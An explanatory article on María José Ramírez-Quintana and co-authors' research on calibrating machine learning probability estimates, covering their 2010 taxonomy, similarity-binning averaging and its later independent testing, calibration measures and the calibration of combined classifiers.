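# María José Ramírez-Quintana's work on the calibration of machine learning probability estimates

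## What calibration means: the 2010 handbook chapter

María José Ramírez-Quintana is a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain. She took a degree in physics and then a doctorate in computer science, and works in a team that evaluates machine learning systems, according to an interview by VRAIN (2026), the university's artificial intelligence institute. She is also the institute's secretary. Between 2009 and 2014 she published several papers on calibration with her colleagues Antonio Bella, Cèsar Ferri and José Hernández-Orallo. They first published a handbook chapter on the field and a new calibration method, then a method for estimating class proportions (2010) and a study of combined classifiers (2012). All four are named on the papers, with no breakdown of who contributed what.

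Calibration is the agreement between a model's probabilities and the frequencies observed later. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into classes, such as spam and ordinary email. Many classifiers also output a probability estimate, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a case is to belong to a class. If the classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the emails given a 0.8 probability of being spam turn out to be spam. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2023, traces the idea to weather forecasting and reproduces a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. Fifteen of those forecasts gave a 40% to 49% chance of rain, and it rained after eight of them (53%).

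Bella came to calibration through a practical problem, which was that the best decision on each of several related problems need not give the best overall result. *An Evaluation of Calibration Methods for Data Mining Models in Simulation Problems* (Bella Sanjuán, 2008), a master's thesis that Ramírez-Quintana supervised with Ferri and Hernández-Orallo, proposed calibrating each model separately and then merging the models in a simulation. The models need calibrating first because merging makes sense only if a probability of 0.8 from one model means the same as 0.8 from another.

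The handbook chapter *Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Bella, Ferri and colleagues, 2010) reviews the common calibration measures and techniques and sorts them into a taxonomy. It begins by observing that two models can have the same overall error but very different distributions of that error over the cases. The chapter's copyright date is 2010, though its authors cite it as 2009, and the publisher reprinted it in a larger collection in 2012.

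One of their examples concerns regression, where the model predicts a number. Model R1 always predicts the true value plus 1. Model R2 is exactly right on n − 1 cases and misses the remaining one by n. Both have a mean absolute error of 1, but R1 is more predictable, and subtracting 1 from every prediction corrects it. Bella and colleagues add that the same subtraction calibrates R2, but this is true only of its average error. Suppose n is 10 and R2's single error is an overshoot. Subtracting 1 brings the average error to zero, but the nine exact predictions are now off by 1 and the tenth is still off by 9, so the mean absolute error rises from 1 to 1.8. The mean squared error does fall, from 10 to 9.

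The matching example for classification has two classifiers, C1 and C2, that are both right in 90% of cases. C1 attaches a confidence of 0.91 to every prediction and C2 a confidence of 0.99. Accuracy cannot tell them apart, though C1 is plainly the better guide to its own reliability. Squared error can. With confidence c, the squared error is (1 − c)² when the prediction is right and c² when it is wrong, so the average is

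0.9 × (1 − c)² + 0.1 × c² = (c − 0.9)² + 0.09.

For C1 this comes to 0.0901 and for C2 to 0.0981. Both include 0.09 because each classifier is wrong one time in ten and its constant confidence doesn't distinguish wrong predictions from right ones. Only the squared gap between c and 0.9 reflects calibration. The difference looks small partly because squared error penalizes overconfidence only mildly. Logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, averages about 0.33 for C1 and 0.47 for C2.

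### Four kinds of calibration

The chapter divides calibration by task (classification or regression) and by what is calibrated (the overall distribution of the outputs or the probabilities attached to individual predictions). The examples in the table illustrate the chapter's definitions.

| | Overall distribution | Individual probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The predicted share of each class matches the true share: a filter marks 30 emails in 100 as spam and 30 are spam, though perhaps not the same 30. | Estimates match frequencies: of the emails that receive 0.8, about 80% are spam. |
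| Regression | The average prediction matches the average true value: predicted house prices average €200,000, and so do the real ones. | Each prediction has a spread of its own, narrow when confidence is high: 20 °C give or take 1 for tomorrow, give or take 5 for next week. |

The forms of calibration in the left-hand column are much easier to achieve, because errors in opposite directions cancel. They are enough for someone who needs only totals, such as the share of positive cases in a new batch, but useless for deciding about one email or one patient. Statisticians make nearly the same distinction. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) separates average calibration, which requires only that the mean estimate equal the overall event rate, from strong calibration, which requires agreement at every value of the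 estimate. Average calibration differs somewhat from the chapter's version for classification, which concerns the whole estimated class distribution, but errors can cancel in both.

The chapter puts classification and regression into one scheme, although notions of calibration for the two tasks developed in separate literatures, according to *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026). That paper carries definitions across from regression to classification, distinguishes full, partial and average calibration, and works out which notions imply which others. Its distinctions are far finer than the chapter's scheme, which sorts calibration into four boxes defined in words. In practice the chapter narrows the scheme further, looking mainly at how errors spread for regression and at how good the probability estimates are for classification. Classification gets most of the chapter's attention, and its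 authors' later method for correcting probabilities belongs in the upper right box.

### Measuring it

A single prediction cannot show whether a classifier is calibrated. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of an estimate of 0.7. The error is 0.3 if the case turns out positive and 0.7 if it turns out negative. But if ten cases each have an estimate of 0.7 and seven are positive, the estimates are perfectly calibrated. Measuring calibration therefore requires groups of cases with similar estimates.

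A reliability diagram shows such groups graphically. The chapter's version divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals and puts each case into the interval that contains its estimate. It then plots a point for each interval, with the mean estimate on the horizontal axis and the fraction of positive cases on the vertical axis. Points near the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate that the estimates are too high. The widely used Python library scikit-learn still draws its calibration curves this way.

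Plotting estimates at the middle of each interval, instead of at their mean, can hide poor calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues show this with eight cases in two intervals. Four cases have an estimate of 0, and one of them is positive. The other four have an estimate of 1, and three of them are positive. Every estimate is off by 0.25 from the observed frequency, yet when plotted at the interval midpoints, 0.25 and 0.75, the two points fall exactly on the diagonal.

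A diagram does not rank models, so people also want a number. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between estimates and outcomes, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better. The four authors usually call it MSE, for mean squared error. (Brier's original version added up the squared differences over all classes, so for two classes it is twice as large.) If K groups of cases each share one estimate, the score splits exactly into two sums:

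Brier score = Σ (n_k / N)(p_k − o_k)² + Σ (n_k / N) o_k(1 − o_k)

Here N is the number of cases, n_k is the number in group k, p_k is their estimate and o_k is the fraction of them that is positive. The left-hand sum is the calibration loss. The right-hand sum is the refinement loss, which is large when groups mix positive and negative cases and zero when every group contains only one kind. The split is usually named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, although Silva Filho and colleagues credit a two-part version to Sanders in 1963. The sum for C1 and C2 above is the same formula with a single group.

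The split shows how a model can be perfectly calibrated but useless. Suppose 30% of patients have a disease, and a model outputs 0.3 for everyone. Exactly 30% of the patients who receive 0.3 are ill, so the calibration loss is zero. The refinement loss is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the doctor has learned nothing about any particular patient. A second model that gives 0.9 to a quarter of the patients and 0.1 to the rest, with matching frequencies, is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.09. If it were slightly overconfident and gave the same patients 0.95 and 0.05, its score would be 0.0925. That is still far below the constant model's 0.21, even though the constant model is better calibrated. A lower Brier score therefore does not by itself prove better calibration. This also applies to the authors' later experiments, where MSE is one of the main measures.

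### The trouble with bins

The most common measure of calibration alone is now the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups the cases into bins as for a reliability diagram, then averages the absolute gaps between mean estimate and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its number of cases. The ECE is 0.01 for C1 and 0.09 for C2. In a worked example by Silva Filho and colleagues, 30 cases fall into five bins with gaps of 0.08, 0.08, 0.24, 0.48 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.187. More than half of that comes from the seven cases in the bin with the 0.48 gap. The constant model that outputs 0.3 for everyone has an ECE of zero.

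Wide bins can hide errors. A bin from 0.6 to 0.8 might hold equal numbers of cases with estimates of 0.62 and 0.78. If 72% of the cases at 0.62 and 68% of those at 0.78 are positive, every estimate is off by 0.10, but the mean estimate and the mean frequency are both 0.70, so the bin shows no error. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) contains a short proof that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the apparent error but never raise it.

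With limited data, however, noise inflates the measured calibration error. Ten cases at an estimate of 0.5 usually won't split five and five, and because the gaps are absolute values, they don't cancel across bins. A perfectly calibrated model with ten such cases would show an average gap of about 0.12. Using more bins leaves fewer cases in each. According to *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, once the bins are fine enough to reveal a given error, the signal-to-noise ratio falls with the square root of the number of bins, so four times as many bins halve it.

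*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) notes that no number of bins is right for every data set, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that binned estimates often need a separate bias correction before they support reliable conclusions. Estimating the true ECE without bins is also difficult. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) reports that the number of samples needed can grow with the square root of the number of distinct possible inputs, which is enormous for images or text.

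The problem appears to be harmless in some cases. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), on models that assign a class to every pixel of an image, recomputed ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. For most methods the value barely changed, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. But images contain so many pixels that noise within bins probably matters little, so the result is weak evidence about a data set with a few hundred cases.

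Researchers have tried several ways to choose or avoid the bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) still evaluates language models with ECE, but uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted correction function, which for the absolute-gap version of the error only has to identify whether an estimate is too high or too low. Lane counts 82 major metrics, with about ten new ones a year since a 2017 paper on miscalibrated neural networks drew attention to the subject. The number of proposals suggests that the matter is unsettled. The Brier score needs no bins but mixes calibration with refinement. Silva Filho and colleagues advise reporting it or a similar score alongside ECE, which seems sound.

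### Three standard corrections

A calibration method corrects the probability estimates of a finished model. Fitting the correction requires a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used in training, because a model tends to look better than it is on its own training cases. The correction uses only estimates and labels, so it works with any kind of classifier. The authors' later papers compare their own method with binning, Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

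Binning is the simplest method. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan introduced it to machine learning in 2001, according to *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023). It sorts the calibration cases by their estimates, divides them into bins (of equal width or with equal numbers of cases) and records the fraction of positives in each. A new case gets the fraction for the bin its estimate falls in. If 50 calibration cases have estimates between 0.7 and 0.8 and 30 of them are positive, a new case at 0.74 gets 0.6, and so does one at 0.79. The main drawback is that any useful distinction within a bin is lost, since ten bins give at most ten different outputs. In the Brier split, binning lowers the calibration loss but may raise the refinement loss.

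Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead. John Platt designed it around 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output is a distance from a boundary and not a probability. The corrected estimate for a raw score s is

1 / (1 + exp(−w·s − b)),

and one chooses w and b to minimise logarithmic loss on the calibration set. With w = 6 and b = −3, for instance, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.77 and a score of 0.3 becomes 0.23. Two parameters need little data, and the fit is quick. To spare data further, Platt split the training set into three parts, trained on two and calibrated on the third in rotation, and averaged the three results.

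Platt scaling's weakness is its fixed S shape. This shape suits underconfident models, whose estimates crowd around 0.5. Overconfident models need a correction that bends the opposite way, and Platt scaling helped little in a simulated test of this case by Silva Filho and colleagues. Its family of curves also excludes the straight line that leaves estimates unchanged. *Beta calibration* points out that applying Platt scaling directly to the probabilities of an already calibrated classifier can therefore make them worse.

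Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw estimate should never get a lower corrected one. Zadrozny and Elkan introduced it to calibration in 2002. Suppose six calibration cases have estimates 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and their outcomes in that order are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The procedure starts with the outcomes as the corrected values and averages neighbouring values wherever the sequence drops. It drops from 1 to 0 after the second case, so the second and third cases are merged and share the average, 0.5. The fourth case is lower than that, so it is merged with them, and the three share 1/3. The corrected values are then 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1. These never fall, so the procedure stops. Among all non-decreasing sequences, this one has the smallest squared error on the calibration set.

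Isotonic regression is in effect binning with bin edges determined by the data. The example also shows a weakness of the method, since a new case at 0.9 gets a probability of exactly 1 from just two observations. The method can adapt to almost any increasing curve when the calibration set is large, but it overfits when the set is small. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling are both still used, and Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) include them among the five methods they benchmark on 21 classifiers.

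The survey by Silva Filho and colleagues covers what came after the chapter. Beta calibration (2017) adds a third parameter to Platt's curve, so that it can bend either way or leave the estimates unchanged. Temperature scaling, a default for neural networks since 2017, divides the network's raw scores by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities. Dirichlet calibration (2019) extends the beta method to many classes. The survey also separates three meanings of calibration when there are more than two classes. Confidence calibration looks only at the most probable class, classwise calibration at each class on its own, and multiclass calibration at the whole set of probabilities. Estimates can be classwise calibrated without being confidence calibrated. In the survey's constructed example of 40 cases, the estimates are calibrated for each class on its own, but among the 20 cases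 where the highest probability is 0.4, the most probable class is correct only 35% of the time. The survey covers regression much less than the chapter does, because it concentrates on classification.

### What a correction cannot change

Calibration does not measure how well a model separates the classes. The usual measure of separation is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A model that ranks perfectly scores 1, and one that gives every case the same estimate scores 0.5.

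The AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so a strictly increasing correction leaves it unchanged. Platt scaling is such a correction whenever w is positive. Isotonic regression never reverses the order but does create ties, which can change the AUC slightly. In the six-case example, the positive case at 0.3 ranked below the negatives at 0.4 and 0.6 before the correction and ties with them afterwards, so the AUC on those cases rises from 7/9 to 8/9. On new data, ties can also lower it. Plain binning can reverse the order of cases in different bins, since a higher bin may happen to contain fewer positives, but cases within a bin all get the same corrected estimate.

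All three methods correct a case's estimate using only the estimate. Two patients who receive 0.7 get the same corrected value, even if one belongs to a group where 90% are ill and the other to a group where 50% are. Lane describes a variant of the reliability diagram that splits each bin by the cases' attributes to reveal such groups, whose errors otherwise cancel. The method that Ramírez-Quintana and her co-authors proposed in 2009 uses those attributes to correct the estimates.

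## Similarity-binning averaging: calibrating with the attributes of each case

In *Similarity-Binning Averaging*, Bella, Ferri and colleagues (2009) call existing calibration methods univariate because these methods ignore a case's attributes. The model has already used the attributes to produce its estimate, but it may have used them badly, and the estimate alone doesn't show where.

Their own method, similarity-binning averaging (SBA), forms a new bin around each new case instead of using fixed bins. It compares cases by their attributes as well as their probability estimates.

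### How the method works

1. Run the finished model on the calibration set and append its estimates to each case's attributes. A patient described by age and blood pressure is now described by age, blood pressure and the model's estimates.
2. Run the model on the new case and append its estimates in the same way.
3. Find the k calibration cases that lie closest to the new one in this enlarged space.
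4. Return the fraction of each class among those k cases.

With k = 10, if seven of the ten neighbours are positive, the corrected estimate is 0.7. The method needs no adjustment for three or more classes, since the class fractions always add up to 1. It has no curve to fit beforehand, but prediction is slower because it searches the whole calibration set for every new case. It also has to store that set, while Platt scaling stores only two numbers. João Gama and Pavel Brazdil had already published the idea of feeding one model's output to another as an extra attribute in their 2000 work on cascade generalization, which the 2009 SBA paper cites.

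Suppose a model gives 0.6 to 100 calibration cases, 60 of which are positive. Its point on a reliability diagram lies exactly on the diagonal. But 50 of the cases are type A, with 45 positives, and 50 are type B, with 15 positives. Binning returns 0.6 for every new case with this estimate. Now suppose an attribute separates the types. Since the estimates are all equal, only the attribute affects the distances, and each case's nearest neighbours are all of its own type. SBA therefore returns about 0.9 for type A and about 0.3 for type B. With exactly those values, the Brier score would fall from 0.24 to 0.15.

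But the frequency among ten neighbours is only a rough estimate of a case's true probability p. Averaging k neighbours adds p(1 − p)/k to the expected squared error, which for k = 10 is a tenth of the refinement loss. The expected Brier score in the example is therefore 0.165. If the attribute were unrelated to the outcome, SBA's expected score would be 0.264, worse than the 0.242 expected from binning, which averages over all 100 cases. So SBA helps only when the attributes carry information that the model missed. A larger k reduces the noise but brings in less similar cases.

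The result need not be monotonic. Suppose the model gives 0.65 to a new type-B case whose nearest neighbours are still the type-B cases at 0.6. SBA returns about 0.3 for it and about 0.9 for a type-A case at 0.6, which reverses the model's order. *Model integration in data mining*, the doctoral thesis that followed (Bella Sanjuán, 2012), describes the method as non-monotonic. Changing the order can be an advantage. The model cannot rank the 100 cases in the example, so its AUC on them is 0.5, and SBA's values of 0.9 and 0.3 raise it to 0.81. However, SBA can also make a good ranking worse.

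The four authors compared SBA with other traditional calibration methods on two calibration measures, and report that it outperformed the most commonly used ones.

### An independent test

Fourteen years later, Wagstaff and Dietterich (2023), two researchers at Oregon State University, tested SBA in much more detail in *Hidden Heterogeneity*. They considered someone who receives a finished model, perhaps a proprietary one, and has their own labelled data but no access to the original training data. They compared SBA, using ten neighbours and Euclidean distance, with Platt scaling (temperature scaling for more than two classes), isotonic regression and binning.

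The tests on tabular data used six classifiers: naive Bayes, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees, a linear support vector machine and a nonlinear one. The data included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and measurements of printed letters. For two-class tasks, each trial used 500 training cases, 500 test cases and calibration sets of 50 to 3,000 cases. The results are averages over ten trials.

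One task was to tell the digit 4 from the digit 9. SBA and the other similarity-based methods generally did badly with small calibration sets. With about 500 cases or more, they greatly improved naive Bayes and the decision tree, and the gains grew with the size of the set, whereas Platt scaling and isotonic regression stopped improving at about 500 cases. The table gives the Brier scores with 3,000 calibration cases. Wagstaff and Dietterich sum the squared errors over both classes, so their scores are on twice the scale of those in the worked example.

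| Classifier | Uncorrected | Platt | Isotonic | SBA | SWC | SWC-HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.493 | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.067 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.168 | 0.156 | 0.066 | 0.059 | 0.044 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.066 | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Linear SVM | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.066 | 0.055 | 0.046 |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.086 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.052 | 0.039 |
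| Boosted trees | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.052 | 0.041 |

The last two columns are Wagstaff and Dietterich's own methods. In similarity-weighted calibration (SWC), the label of every calibration case contributes to the new case's estimate, with a weight that depends on how similar the two cases are. They measure similarity with a random forest trained on the calibration set. Two cases are similar if many of the forest's trees put them in the same final group. The forest learns from the labels which attributes matter, and can give the model's estimate more influence where that estimate is useful. SWC-HH also drops calibration cases whose similarity falls below a threshold.

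These results largely support the 2009 claim, provided there is plenty of calibration data. Wagstaff and Dietterich's full tables cover seven data sets and six classifiers, with 3,000 calibration cases for two-class problems and 5,000 for problems with more classes. SBA has a lower Brier score than all three older methods in 36 of the 42 combinations. Five of the six exceptions involve the random forest, which was usually among the better models before calibration. The sixth is the linear support vector machine on the easy task of telling 1 from 7, where SBA worsened the uncalibrated score from 0.016 to 0.020.

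SBA usually did worse than the newer methods. Wagstaff and Dietterich write that SWC and SWC-HH consistently outperformed it on the 4-versus-9 task, and SWC did better in 31 of the 42 combinations in the full tables. But SBA beat SWC for all six classifiers on the 3-versus-8 task. César Ferri told Wagstaff and Dietterich in 2022 that SBA's developers had since begun to weight each neighbour by the inverse of its distance. This weighted version was the best method on the letter data for every classifier except the random forest.

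The uncorrected scores in the table range from 0.074 to 0.493, but after SBA all six lie between 0.065 and 0.067. Each digit has 784 attributes, one for each pixel, and the model adds only two probabilities, so the pixels almost entirely determine which cases are neighbours, and the original model hardly affects the result.

In the letter data, by contrast, each case has 16 attributes and 26 class probabilities, and SBA's scores range from 0.184 to 0.228, in the same order as the uncorrected ones. SBA can evidently use a model's estimates when the attributes don't dominate the distance between cases. Giving the estimates more weight in that distance might solve the problem, although someone would then have to choose the weight.

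### When attributes help

Wagstaff and Dietterich explain the pattern with what they call hidden heterogeneity. A model has it when it gives the same estimate to groups of cases whose true probabilities differ, as with types A and B above.

To measure hidden heterogeneity for a new case, they collect the calibration cases with similar estimates and train a small classifier (an ensemble of 50 decision trees) only on those cases. The hidden heterogeneity is the amount by which this local classifier lowers the original model's Brier score, or zero if it doesn't lower it. In the example, a local classifier that distinguished the two types would lower the score from 0.24 to 0.15, so the hidden heterogeneity would be 0.09, or 0.18 with squared errors summed over both classes. SWC-HH sets its similarity threshold at half the summed figure, which here is 0.09.

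The improvement from SWC and SWC-HH rose strongly with measured hidden heterogeneity across the tabular data, while the improvement from Platt and temperature scaling rose much less strongly. An artificial data set with two interlocking crescents shows why. A linear support vector machine can draw only a straight boundary between them, so in a diagonal band it gives similar estimates to cases that could be distinguished by their attributes. SWC made its largest changes in this band and lowered the Brier score from 0.218 to 0.133. Platt scaling raised it slightly, to 0.223.

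The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because hidden heterogeneity is itself the improvement that one tree-based local method achieves on the calibration set, and so should be expected to predict the improvement from another local method. Local methods can also help a lot when the measured value is low. On the letter data it was 0.00 for the linear support vector machine, yet SBA reduced the Brier score from 0.331 to 0.214 and the distance-weighted version reduced it to 0.174, compared with 0.263 for temperature scaling. The measured value may have been so low because, with 26 classes, too few calibration cases had similar estimates for the local classifier to learn anything. A high value is therefore a good reason to try a local method, though one may still be worth trying when the value is low.

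For image networks, low hidden heterogeneity did correctly indicate that similarity-based calibration was not the best choice. Wagstaff and Dietterich tested three trained networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, and measured similarity with the networks' internal features instead of raw pixels. Hidden heterogeneity was only 0.01 to 0.03, and temperature scaling or isotonic regression gave the best results. They add that distances between such features are often a poor guide to similarity, so another representation might reveal heterogeneity that this one missed.

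### Calibration or a second classifier?

SBA closely resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a case's class from the most similar labelled cases. SBA adds only the first model's estimates to the attributes. One can object that this replaces the model instead of correcting it. Wagstaff and Dietterich reply that every calibration method stacks a second model on the first. Platt scaling, for instance, is a logistic regression with one input.

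The reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the part of the objection that matters in practice. Platt scaling can do nothing without the original estimates, whereas SBA would probably have done as well on the digit data with no original model. In distinguishing 4s from 9s, SBA raised the accuracy of naive Bayes from 75% to 96% and brought the other five classifiers to between 96% and 97%. Isotonic regression, which used only the estimates, raised naive Bayes to 87%. Most of SBA's gain there must have come from new information about the digits, which lowers the refinement loss, and only part from better calibration in the narrow sense.

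The experiment also favoured methods that learn from attributes, because SBA had 3,000 calibration cases to work with, while the model it was correcting had only 500 training cases. Wagstaff and Dietterich's tables don't include a new classifier trained directly on the calibration set, which would be the natural comparison, or nearest neighbours without the appended estimates. These two comparisons would show how much of SBA's performance comes from the first model. Until someone makes them, the case for SBA is strongest when the model cannot be retrained and the data have few attributes.

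Some users will reject any method that can change the predicted class. Temperature scaling never changes it, so a hospital that has approved a model for its accuracy can apply temperature scaling without a new review. Wagstaff and Dietterich accept that such cases exist, but they mostly agree with Ramírez-Quintana and her co-authors, who saw no need to preserve the order of the estimates when accuracy could also improve.

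SBA has another weakness that is easier to fix. It always uses ten neighbours and counts them equally, however far away they are. SWC computes a total similarity for each new case, which Wagstaff and Dietterich call calibration support. With 3,000 calibration digits, this support was typically around 900. When they rotated all the test digits by 90 degrees, it dropped to about 300, a clear sign that the calibration set no longer fitted the data. SBA users could detect such a mismatch by monitoring the distances to the ten neighbours.

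### Comparisons and local methods since 2025

The large comparison that Manokhin and Grønhaug published in January 2026 did not include SBA or any other method that looks up a case's neighbours. It tested Platt scaling, isotonic regression, beta calibration, Venn–Abers predictors and a newer method, Pearsonify, on tabular tasks with two classes. Venn–Abers predictors run isotonic regression twice, once with the new case counted as negative and once as positive. On average, Venn–Abers predictors reduced logarithmic loss by 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression increased it slightly and Pearsonify markedly. Beta calibration helped most often, 67% of the time, and Platt scaling helped just under half the time.

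So two of the methods compared with SBA in 2009 are no longer the strongest alternatives on this kind of data. The study also gives a reason for caution about calibration sets as large as SBA needs. Some of the strongest models, including the tree ensemble CatBoost, ranked higher on logarithmic loss without calibration. Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that holding back a calibration set may explain part of the worse performance, because it leaves less data for training. Wagstaff and Dietterich kept the training set at a fixed size, so their results do not include this effect.

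*CalArena*, a large benchmark from May 2026, likewise covers methods that take only the estimate as input. Besides isotonic regression, these include spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve, and BBQ, which averages over many possible binnings.

Research on methods that use the attributes has nevertheless grown. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, call a model locally calibrated if each of its estimates is close to the class frequencies among nearby cases, with closer cases counting more. They prove that, with enough data, a locally calibrated model is also calibrated for the whole set of class probabilities. However, a calibrated model may not be locally calibrated. The model in the worked example has no calibration error at 0.6, but it is off by 0.3 for both types.

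Unlike SBA, their method, LoCal Nets, uses neighbours to train a small network, which then makes the predictions itself. The network is trained to produce estimates that agree with the frequencies around each case. It also learns new features in which the neighbourhoods reflect the classes better. This addresses the problem SBA had with pixels, where distance in the raw attributes was a crude measure of similarity. On CIFAR-10, LoCal Nets reduced the average local error by 36% and the largest by about 64%. The method is designed to reduce these errors, but Barbera and colleagues report that it also stayed competitive on the usual measures. Their survey of local methods starts with papers from 2022, long after SBA.

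By October 2026, researchers were using LoCal as a baseline. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) fits LoCal alongside temperature scaling and measures local error after compressing a network's features to 50 dimensions.

*Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026), from the same month, comes closest to SBA. It mixes an existing estimate (the anchor) with the class frequencies among a case's neighbours. It chooses the mixture and the number of neighbours by predicting each calibration case from the others. Wagstaff and Dietterich had suggested this kind of hybrid of global and local correction as future work. Where the attributes add nothing, the method can leave the anchor unchanged, whereas the noise of the ten neighbours always affects SBA's estimates.

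The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the bias of the chosen estimate disappears as the data grow. The proof compares this estimate with a purely local one, whose neighbourhood shrinks while the number of cases inside it increases. The local estimate approaches the true probability, so a mixture with a lasting bias would eventually show a larger error and not be selected. SBA with k fixed at 10 has no such guarantee. Its neighbours get closer as the calibration set grows, but it still averages only ten of them, so its estimate for a case with a true probability of 0.5 will typically be off by about 0.16.

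## Calibration when several classifiers are combined

Separately trained classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their probability estimates often gives a better estimate than any one classifier does. In *On the effect of calibration in classifier combination*, published in *Applied Intelligence* (online in 2012, in print in 2013), Bella Sanjuán, Ferri Ramírez and colleagues examined whether to calibrate before averaging, after it, or both. They argue that a combination depends on how well calibrated its members are, as well as on their quality and diversity.

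### Before the average

Monotonic calibration never reverses a single classifier's ranking, but it can change the ranking of a combination of classifiers. For example, it can change how the combination ranks a positive and a negative case when classifier A ranks them correctly and an overconfident classifier B ranks them the wrong way round.

| | Positive case | Negative case |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
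| B, uncalibrated | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Average of A and uncalibrated B | 0.65 | 0.725 |
| B, calibrated | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Average of A and calibrated B | 0.575 | 0.55 |

Calibrated B still gives the negative case the higher estimate, but its two estimates are now only 0.05 apart instead of 0.25. A's are 0.10 apart, so the average follows A's order. In a plain average, a classifier's influence on the ranking depends on how widely its estimates are spread, and an overconfident classifier's estimates are spread too widely. Calibration stops B from determining the order merely because its estimates are too extreme, but it won't give the right order for every pair of cases, since B will sometimes be right where A is wrong.

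It matters whether calibration comes before or after averaging, because a monotonic correction applied to the average can't fix a wrong ranking. *Probabilistic Fusion and Calibration of Neural Speaker Diarization Models* (2025) studies models that work out who is speaking when in a recording. It reports that combining the models was more effective when their estimates for each short stretch of audio were calibrated first.

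### After the average

Averaging the outputs of calibrated classifiers doesn't guarantee a calibrated result. Suppose the two classes are equally common and two classifiers are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both give a new case a 0.8 probability of being positive. If the case is positive, the chance that both favour the positive class is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it is negative, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The true probability is therefore 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, but the average is only 0.8 because averaging doesn't count the second classifier's agreement as additional evidence.

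In *Combining probability forecasts* (2010), Ranjan and Gneiting state that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning its estimates stay too far from 0 and 1. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Hora with a similar proof in 2004 for forecasts that give a probability distribution for a numerical quantity.

For two classifiers the reason takes only a little algebra. Let p and q be their calibrated estimates, y the outcome (1 or 0) and m = wp + (1 − w)q the weighted average. Because p is calibrated, the mean of py equals the mean of p², and the same holds for q. Substituting these gives

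mean of m(y − m) = w(1 − w) × mean of (p − q)².

If m were calibrated, the left side would be zero, but the right side is positive whenever both classifiers have some weight and sometimes disagree. Since y − m averages zero, a positive left side means that outcomes tend to lie above m when m is high and below it when m is low, so the average is underconfident.

The right side also equals the amount by which averaging improves the Brier score over the weighted mean of the two classifiers' own scores. The disagreement that makes averaging worthwhile therefore also spoils the calibration. In the example, the classifiers disagree on 32% of cases, with one giving 0.8 and the other 0.2. With equal weights, the right side and the improvement are both 0.25 × 0.32 × 0.36 = 0.0288. Averaging lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.131, and calibrating the average lowers it further, to 0.118.

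Temperature scaling can make this correction. With two classes, a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which turns 0.8 into about 0.941 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. Ranjan and Gneiting's beta-transformed linear pool instead passes the average through a curve with two fitted parameters. With both parameters set to 3, it turns 0.8 into 0.942.

The right amount of sharpening depends on how much evidence the classifiers share. If the second classifier were a copy of the first, 0.8 would already be correct and a temperature of 0.5 would make the result overconfident. Choosing the correction therefore requires either labelled cases to fit it or an assumption about independence. *A Bayesian Approach to Strong Lens Finding* (2023) combined classifiers that search sky surveys for galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. It tried a generalised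 mean and Bayesian rules, one of which assumes independence. It calibrated the classifiers first and warned that the combined score might need calibrating again.

### The experiments of 2012

Bella Sanjuán and three colleagues analysed both simulated probabilities and real data. They drew the simulated probabilities from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its tails cut off. Simulation lets researchers vary a classifier's quality and calibration separately, which is hard to do with trained models. The real data came from 30 datasets, and the measures included the Brier score (which they call MSE) and AUC. Averaging such scores over datasets is questionable, because an MSE of 0.1 may be excellent on one problem and poor on another. The researchers acknowledge this, and they use the averages only for presentation and run their statistical tests on the individual results.

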